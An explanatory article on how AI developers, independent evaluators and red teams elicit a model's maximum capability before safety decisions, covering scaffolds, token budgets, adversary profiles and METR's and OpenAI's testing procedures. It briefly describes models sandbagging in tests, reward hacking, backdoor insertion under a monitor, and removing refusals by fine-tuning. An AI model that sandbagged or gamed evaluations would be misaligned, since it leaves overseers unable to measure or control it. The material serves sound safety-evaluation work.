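# Who should be responsible for eliciting an AI model's maximum capability before a safety decision

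## What it means to elicit a model's maximum capability

Capability elicitation is the effort to get the strongest performance an AI model can give. Testers prompt the model carefully, give it tools, let it work longer or train it further, and record the best result. This matters most before a safety decision, which is a decision to release, restrict, add safeguards to or withhold a model based on what it can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen needs protections that a weaker model does not, so someone has to find out whether a model has that ability before anyone can choose its protections. Running a standard test once is not enough, because the same model gives different results under different conditions.

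### Why a model has no single score

A large language model takes in text and produces text. What else it can do depends on the wording of the prompt and the tools available to it, such as a web browser or a terminal for running code. Testers usually connect these through a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that also provides memory, retries and control logic. They also set an inference budget, the amount of computation the model may use on one attempt, usually counted in tokens (fragments of words). Further training on examples of a task can also raise its score on that task.

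The companies that develop models train them to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Where they can, testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained or adjusted not to refuse. Like filters, monitoring and access limits, refusals are a safeguard that keeps people from misusing a capability without removing it.

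The choice of set-up can greatly change a model's test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

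Effects of that size are not universal. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the model scored between 72 and 74 on a well-known set of programming tasks across several scaffolds, and even with its reasoning mode switched off. A tester who tried only one scaffold would have been nearly right on those tasks but wrong by a factor of fourteen or more on the buffer overflows, and could not have told from the first score which case applied. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the capability.

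Most benchmarks report average performance over many tasks, but a safety decision often depends more on the best case, meaning what the model can achieve when someone with enough resources works around incidental failures. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that they call for different kinds of testing. An average needs a large sample. The best case may need only a few attempts, but a person has to clear away obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a policy refusal, a broken server or a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), which is impractical for more than a handful of tasks. Even without human help, the gap between the two figures can be wide, and the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can try again. On one set of artificial tool-use tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, OpenAI's GPT-5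 solved 62% with one try at each task and 82% with four.

### A test that runs out of room

Suppose a tester asks a model to find an obscure fact on the web. The model searches and opens pages, and everything it reads goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. After dozens of pages, the window is full. The run stops without an answer, and the tester records a failure.

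Now the tester changes only the scaffold. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the earlier steps with a short summary, and the model carries on from there. This time the model finds the fact. Nobody has retrained it or made the question easier, so the model already had the ability during the first run, and the first test failed to detect it.

DeepSeek's researchers measured this effect on BrowseComp, a benchmark of such searches. Their model could hold 128,000 tokens in context, and more than a fifth of the test cases exceeded that limit. With no remedy, the model scored 51.4. When the scaffold summarised the overflowing record and restarted the search from the summary, the score rose to as much as 60.2. A cruder remedy did best in this comparison. The scaffold discarded the record of all earlier tool calls whenever the window was more than 80% full, and the model scored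 67.6. A careful tester who noticed the problem and chose the obvious fix, summaries, would therefore still have reported a score about seven points too low.

Context is only one of the limits that can end a run early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity. A low score may therefore reflect the set-up rather than the model.

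### Why a result is a lower bound

A little notation makes the general point exact. Let $S$ be the collection of all set-ups that someone could use with a model, each one a combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and further training. Let $c(s)$ be the model's success rate on some task under set-up $s$. The model's maximum capability on the task is then

$$C = \max_{s \in S} c(s).$$

A tester has time for only some of the set-ups, a smaller collection $T$, and finds

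$$m = \max_{s \in T} c(s).$$

Because $T$ lies inside $S$, $m$ cannot exceed $C$. The elicitation gap, $C - m$, is the capability beyond what the test measured that a stronger effort would have revealed. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves such a gap. The tester knows $m$ but not $C$, so they cannot calculate the gap from the results.

Success at a task proves that the model can do it, but failure proves only that the model did not do it under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a capability optimally. Developers also accept that testing can miss capabilities. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

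The inequality holds for true success rates, but a score from a handful of attempts can be too high by luck. It also applies only to the task in the test. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity quiz will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but using that score to estimate how well it could attack a real network requires a separate assumption, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

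Barnett and Thiergart say that testers cannot establish a ceiling on a model's capability with present methods, which infer capability from observed behaviour. They allow one exception in principle. If the worry is misuse by people, testers need only consider what people could get out of the model, and if they are better at this than any attacker, their failure to find a dangerous use is informative. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* applies the same idea more optimistically. Its argument depends on whether a red team has more labour and skill than the attackers it stands in for. In the essay's example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model. The test score alone would not establish a ceiling without this comparison, and the ceiling applies only to those attackers. Barnett and Thiergart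 doubt that testers could match a hostile state, and if the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leak, attackers can do everything that the testers did. The comparison also doesn't help if the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human drew out, or might have underperformed on purpose during testing (sandbagging).

A score can fall short of a model's maximum capability because elicitation was weak or because the tests were too easy. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, had the second problem in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its capability, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR concluded that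 it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### From a test to a safety decision

Redwood Research describes the early steps between a test and a decision. The developer chooses a risk and a way to measure it, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model might insert into the company's code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one but is safe to run, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches. A red team elicits the strongest attacks it can, and the developer uses the results to estimate what could happen in real use.

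The developer then compares the estimate with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy or the law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer can go ahead with the model's existing protections. Many developers present this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to Barnett and Thiergart, such cases often assume that if a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with it. Under-elicitation makes that assumption false without leaving any sign that it has done so.

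If a developer had set a hypothetical threshold at half of the vulnerabilities in the buffer overflow example, the model would pass at 5%, but at 71% it would need stronger safeguards or have to stay unreleased. A developer that relied on the earlier test would have approved a dangerous model in good faith. Overestimating capability also does harm, since it delays a useful product or restricts it needlessly, but the developer can lift a restriction later, and nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. This difference is the argument for adding a safety margin to the measured score, to allow for capability that later or better elicitation may reach.

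Real thresholds are seldom as precise as a percentage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's concern about models that speed up AI research begins when the pace of progress is double what it was before AI contributed. Anthropic judged that this had not yet happened, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and written with access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

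Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on measured capability when it considers whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. In principle, this risk could be low because the models are unable to do the harm, because they are not disposed to, or because someone would stop them. The report appeals to all three reasons. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that a severe and pervasive disposition to pursue such aims is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that precautions are likely, or at least somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe if the models do misbehave.

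The claim about capabilities depends directly on elicitation. If the models can do more than the tests found, the conclusion rests on the argument's other two claims alone. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes. METR reviewed this part of the report in October, but it could not settle the matter without new tests of the models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

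### Three parties and four jobs

Three parties could do the elicitation: the developer, independent evaluators or adversarial red teams. The developer has the model, the computing power and the engineers who know the model best, but it also has a product to sell. Independent evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits and firms, such as METR and the AI Security Institute, that test the developer's models. Adversarial red teams are people paid or invited to make a model do what its developer says it cannot or will not do.

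Responsibility for elicitation covers four separate jobs. The first is setting the standard, which means deciding which abilities to test, how hard to try and what result counts as dangerous. The second is doing the elicitation. The third is paying for it, including salaries, computing time and fees. The fourth is judging whether the effort was sufficient to support the safety decision. A developer does all four when it tests its own model against its own policy, at its own expense, and then declares the tests adequate.

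Developers and outside evaluators often split the work of elicitation and judging in ways that a phrase like "independent evaluation" obscures. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. So Anthropic did most of the elicitation, and METR did most of the outside judging. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and signed off on the final version. METR (2026) assessed the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on the same payment and editing terms.

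Judging sufficiency is the easiest job to overlook, because it can seem the same as asking whether the developer got the answer right. METR (2026) separated the two questions in its May review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR considered the work behind the claim inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own evaluations.

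## Deciding how strong the elicitation must be

Whether an elicitation effort was sufficient depends on whose effort it had to match. The maximum $C$ covers every set-up that anyone could use, including those of a well-funded state. Most safety decisions need something narrower, which is the most that a particular adversary could get out of the model. Let $S_A$ be the set-ups within reach of an adversary $A$. The figure that matters is then

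$$C_A = \max_{s \in S_A} c(s),$$

and the test is strong enough if the tester's best result, $m$, is at least $C_A$. The tester does not have to copy the adversary's methods, only to do as well by some means. Somebody has to write down who $A$ is before assigning the work. Otherwise the testers cannot know when they have finished, and nobody can judge whether they did enough.

### Naming the adversary

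*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each needs its own entry because a group can have plenty of money but lack a biologist.

An ordinary user reaches the model through the developer's product, with its tools and safeguards in place, and works on it for perhaps a few evenings. A skilled criminal group can write its own scaffold, open many accounts and pay for long runs. Testers should assume that such a group will get past the refusals, which is a reason to test a helpful-only model. Someone who steals the weights escapes the filters, monitoring and account limits and can train the model further, so a test without further training does not reproduce what a thief can do. Anyone who downloads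 an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, starts from the same position. A state might steal the weights and keep a large staff working on them for months.

The American research organisation RAND, in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, sorted attackers into five categories of capacity. Zhang describes the scheme's "professional opportunistic" effort as one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees rank above that, and the priority operations of the most capable states rank highest. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state spends on it, because states reuse tools and infrastructure. A dollar budget is therefore a better measure of a criminal group's capacity than of an intelligence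 service's.

The budget should include the resources an adversary uses before the attack as well as during it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave an imagined attacker eight GPU-hours, or one high-end AI chip running for eight hours. That was enough to improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the baseline, without help from a stronger model or outside data.

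Wei and colleagues also separate targets that an attacker can retry freely, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from live systems that lock accounts after a few failures. The difference can decide the result. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, five independent attempts give a 5% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A tester who reports the best of five has made an assumption, stated or not, about how many times the attacker will try.

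Developers seldom specify the actors whose resources their elicitation should match. Zhang compared the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a coding start-up, was unusually specific in describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft commits to extrapolating its elicitation resources to those of the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 75% on this point and noted that it could say more about what those resources are. Zhang argues that nobody can check whether elicitation is "realistic" until the developer has specified the actor. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax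 had mostly published no descriptions of these actors.

### The bounding adversary

Once the developer has named an adversary, Redwood Research's four steps (risk metric, proxy task, elicitation and extrapolation to real use) can turn a test result into an upper bound. The bound comes from the elicitation step, where the developer replaces the people or the model it does not trust with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. This adversary is the red team that outmatches the attackers if the worry is misuse, or a version of the model the developer has built to behave as badly as the real one plausibly might if the worry is the model's own conduct.

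The argument can fail at any step. A metric that counts backdoors will miss a model that steals data. A proxy task can overstate or understate what a model can do. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this Anthropic model on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for it to attack. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended network. The model also failed to complete a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

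Elicitation fails against human adversaries when the red team is less skilled than they are. The model itself may also underperform deliberately, but Redwood Research expects more ordinary problems too. Testers may have too few human demonstrations to train the model on, or the model may do worse when it imitates people than when it works in its own way. Agents can work differently from people. In one set of AI research tasks, they called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did.

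Extrapolation is the hardest step to secure over time. Redwood Research limits its detailed argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and doubts that a developer could produce a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve, and restrict the model if necessary. After an open release, it can still repeat the test but can no longer restrict the model. The bound for an open-weight model would therefore be partly a forecast, because it would have to cover other people's future improvements.

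### What a larger budget buys

The inference budget is one of the easiest parts of an adversary's effort to vary. McFadyen and colleagues used data on 12 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They tested six of these models on five benchmarks in a controlled experiment, and took results for two cyber benchmarks from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

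The researchers used one simple scaffold throughout. It summarised earlier work when the context grew too long and, in the main experiment, let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. The models worked both without feedback, when they learned only that the scaffold had saved their answer, and with feedback, when they learned whether it was correct or, on the medical benchmark, received a partial score. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition, except that the cyber tests used only the condition with feedback.

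| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
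| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Cyber capture-the-flag (71 hacking tasks) | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated network) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The two large gains are averages with a spread nearly as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone asking for expert judgement on an open-ended question usually does not, so a test with feedback may overstate what they could obtain.

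The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that performance on the same benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

A model's score can level off before it reaches the model's maximum. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget, and longer attempts added almost nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success on any of them as a pass, the pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, however, three of the more recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

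The cyber results matter most for a safety decision because most models were still improving when the budget ran out. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, AISI found that models kept making progress as the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and its performance was still rising at the limit. According to AISI, no model has completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have found that no model could complete it.

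AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. Its curve had flattened by 100 million tokens in the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, but with most of the attack complete. The curve of a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also flattened, probably because the model could get no further.

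A large budget also reveals little if the model does not use it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) gave two models up to 2,000 turns to exploit software vulnerabilities. With a standard scaffold, the models stopped on their own before the limit in more than 90% of runs. A scaffold that kept them working raised their average capability score from about 3 to about 5, although the gains shrank as the runs went on. Testers therefore need to record how much of the budget a model used as well as how much they gave it.

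### Checking whether the curve is still rising

McFadyen and colleagues measure growth at the end of a test with a short formula. Let $y(b)$ be the score, in percent, at a budget of $b$ tokens, and let "cap" be the largest budget tested. Then

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}.$$

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing by $\log_{10}(2)$ converts the gain into points per tenfold increase.

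Suppose a model scores 46% at 50 million tokens and 52% at 100 million. Then $g = 6 / 0.301$, or about 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 52% is not a ceiling. The study counts growth below one point per tenfold increase as weak. At the 20-point rate, the model would reach about 72% at a billion tokens. It might not, but a tester who reported 52% as the maximum would be assuming that growth stopped exactly when the testing budget ran out.

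The formula is imprecise when attempts are few. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the numerator is the share of attempts that first succeeded in the second half of the budget. Twelve FrontierMath problems with five attempts each make 60 attempts, so one late success adds 1.7 points to the score and 5.5 to $g$, far above the threshold for weak growth. The curve looks flat only if no attempt succeeds late. Even then, the result applies only to that scaffold and that way of spending the tokens, as the HealthBench results showed.

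### Where to stop

One objection is that "maximum" has no natural stopping point. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same amount with every doubling of the budget, so another doubling would usually have raised it further. AISI also estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that the largest useful token budget has been growing over time. On this view, a developer could never finish eliciting capabilities, and a critic could always ask for another run.

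But a safety decision depends on $C_A$ rather than $C$. If the adversary is one skilled person with $10,000 and three weeks, testers can stop once they have clearly outspent and outworked that person. The curve may still be rising at that point, but this adversary lacks the means to go further. The developer can add a safety margin in case it has underestimated the adversary.

This reply works for individuals and gangs, provided that the developer states the budget in money and time and converts it to tokens at current prices. As tokens get cheaper, the same $10,000 buys a longer run, so the old result no longer covers someone with that budget. The reply largely fails for states. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.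 When the adversary can outspend any tester, a cautious developer has to assume that the capability is there and rely on security and safeguards instead.

Another stopping rule uses the cost per success, which Irregular proposes tracking. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, it should first fall and then rise, once the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless runs. AISI suggests that the budget at which this cost is lowest is a sensible one. That budget fits a criminal who attacks many targets for profit, but someone who needs a single success against one target may spend well beyond it.

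AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes a tool that determines how many times to repeat a test. It stops testing when the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and it requires more data when the estimate is below 1%, because the purpose of the test may be to find a single rare success. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. The tool reduces uncertainty about a score under a given set-up, but it cannot show whether a better scaffold or a larger budget would raise that score. For the budget, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more computation still lets the model solve harder tasks.

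AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares them over time. It acknowledges that this low cap understates what the models can do, but without it the newest ones succeed too often for AISI to measure the trend. AISI estimates that under the cap, current frontier models can complete cyber tasks that take a human about two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, its estimate rises to tasks of about 14 hours. Using the trend figure as a measure of maximum capability would therefore understate it by a factor of about seven.

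Readers can spot that kind of mistake only if the testers publish the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources describing how developers and others had run the study's five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Who can afford the test

Single runs are still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At the average cost, running each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times would cost about $3,550, which a small nonprofit could afford.

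Longer tasks can cost much more to test. AISI reports that some evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens, and cites a software-rebuilding test in which a model used up to a billion. If 50 million tokens cost $60, a billion would cost $1,200 at the same rate, and the same 355 runs would cost $426,000. That would cover one model with one scaffold, excluding staff salaries.

Tests that need less computation are mostly useful for ranking models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that cut the computation for HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. A ranking is enough for choosing a product, but a safety decision depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a small sample of tasks can easily miss the rare success that would show it has.

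The cost falls unevenly on the three parties. A developer runs the model on computing power it already owns or rents in bulk, while outsiders have to buy tokens or ask for them. If an independent evaluator or red team has less to spend than the criminal group it is imitating, it must make up the difference with skill or get computing power from the developer or a government.

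## Carrying out elicitation so that others can check it

Two teams can spend the same budget on the same model and report different maximum scores because only one of them noticed a broken tool. Outsiders can't tell from the score alone which team did the better job, so the testers have to record what went wrong in their runs and what they did and did not fix. METR worked out a procedure for this in 2024 and included it, as guidelines for capability elicitation, in its *Resources*, a collection of materials for testing models for dangerous autonomous abilities. METR called the collection an early working draft and hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the elicitation within a month.

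### METR's procedure

Testers aim for a score that covers what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without having to make every improvement themselves. They start with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold they can get. The scaffold must at least provide a command line, room to reason step by step and some way to handle tasks too long for the model's context window. If the testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the strongest.

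The developer has most of what this step requires. It holds the weights, so it can fine-tune the model or make a helpful-only version, and METR expected developers to have much better scaffolds than its own. An independent evaluator has to ask for these things. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently its equivalent of a helpful-only model), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding scaffold. A red team working through the public product gets none of this.

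The testers next practise on a development set, a group of tasks whose results will not count. They look for the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and run the tasks again. They can stop once they have removed the trivial faults and dealt with every major type of failure. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five biggest types and the only failures that keep appearing are of new types.

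Elicitation that others can check requires knowledge of the model's quirks and full transcripts of everything the model wrote and did. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found that OpenAI's interface had no setting for generating several candidate actions at once. METR's scaffold therefore used more tokens on each action, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest until then.

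### Three kinds of failure

METR sorts a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. A failure is spurious if it has little to do with ability and a general fix would remove it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, the model sometimes filled a command with so much blank space that the command broke, which simple error handling could have prevented. METR also counts refusals on ethical grounds as spurious, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them.

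A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A more recent possible example is Claude Mythos 5, which METR saw make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. The remaining kind of failure is a trade-off, where a fix for one task may cause problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix that run but might cause careless mistakes on other tasks.

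An attentive person with no expertise in the task should be able to spot a spurious failure and correct it. Such failures should also recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that testers can correct, but one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates the difficulty more likely has poor judgement.

In the GPT-4o evaluation, METR had human annotators identify the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. It classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs. METR also tried repairing by hand one kind of spurious failure, in which the model suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It rewound ten such runs to that point and sampled new actions until one followed from the earlier reasoning. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, identified the mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it,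 so a scaffold could probably have caught such mistakes automatically.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much the result can depend on how failures are classified. Testers understate the model's capability if they classify a spurious failure as real, and overstate it if they make the opposite mistake. The developer often knows best whether a failure would be easy to fix, but it also benefits from calling failures real, because that keeps the score down. METR therefore wants a written summary of the reason for each failure, so that a third party can read the transcripts and check the classification.

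### The final test and the statement

Testers take the final result from a separate test set. They correct spurious failures there by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, repairing the run and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected, and may do the same with trade-offs if they have already made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set.

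Keeping the two sets apart matters because testers who adjust a prompt until it works on certain tasks partly fit it to those tasks. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls mixing the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide recommends that testers explore by hand on two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items and take the final score from the other 20–30%, which they should not look at beforehand.

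METR's current practice uses different proportions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then run every task in a larger test set six times. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but crashes, faulty tasks and human review stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. The Network's guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of items in the tuning set is usually what matters.

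Outsiders have an advantage at this step because they can write tasks the developer has never seen. Running those tasks on the developer's servers could expose them, so METR requires zero data retention for its private tasks, meaning the provider keeps no copy. OpenAI did not offer this for the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with readable reasoning.

The testers then look for signs that the results are unreliable. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation, and occasional success on very hard ones may be luck. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task, to use METR's example, the instructions may be ambiguous or something may keep crashing. If reruns and exclusions lower the total score, METR treats that as evidence that someone is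 gaming the evaluation.

Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy, predictable way to greatly improve the model's performance, and that any safety margin they have used is large enough. They do not have to prove that no such improvement exists, because METR accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works within a week.

An independent evaluator can honestly sign this statement and still be wrong, because the developer may know of a technique that it has not shared. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR addressed this by asking OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR did not independently verify these answers and assumed in its assessment that they were true.

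A signed statement is more credible if someone later tests it. METR suggests asking another team to try to beat the score, and comparing any forecast with what later agents achieve. An adversarial red team has the right motive for the first check, but without the helpful-only model and the original transcripts it would spend much of its time repeating work. When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method and had not confirmed by experiment that its three kinds of failure were distinct. The guidelines are a reasoned proposal that the GPT-4o results only partly support.

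### OpenAI's playbook

METR's procedure is for testers who want to know the most a model can do, but people also test models for other reasons. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) separates three kinds of claim and matches each with a scaffold.

| Claim | Scaffold it calls for | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this kind of task | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Scaffold, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, cost, and why the set-up is a fair test of the claim |
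| One model does better than another | One shared scaffold, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared set-up, token use, cost and known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand a given attacker | A set-up designed to produce the strongest attack that this adversary could credibly mount | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the scaffold and the effort allowed |

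A safety decision needs evidence of what a model can do. For comparisons between models, OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example of a suitably standardised measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Because METR also uses time horizons in its risk assessments, it supplements the standard test with other checks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried different scaffolds, examined whether more tokens would help and read samples of the model's reasoning.

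OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, arguing that outsiders should not test a model with weaker tools than its ordinary users have. This is a sensible minimum, but Codex should not be the only scaffold used. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with the Codex scaffold, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own. The task sets differed, but METR still expected Codex to do worse in a direct comparison. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, by contrast, GPT-5.5 did better with a scaffold that condensed its earlier context. The developer's knowledge of its model is useful, but testers should still try several scaffolds on the development set and report how each did.

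OpenAI believes every report should state the claim, describe the tasks and identify the exact system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards. It should give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, and explain how the testers elicited the result. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the report should call it a lower bound.

OpenAI also wants testers to explain how they looked for problems that distort scores. Refusals, faulty tasks and sandbagging can make a model look weaker than it is. Contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training or can find them online, makes it look stronger. So does reward hacking, where the model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

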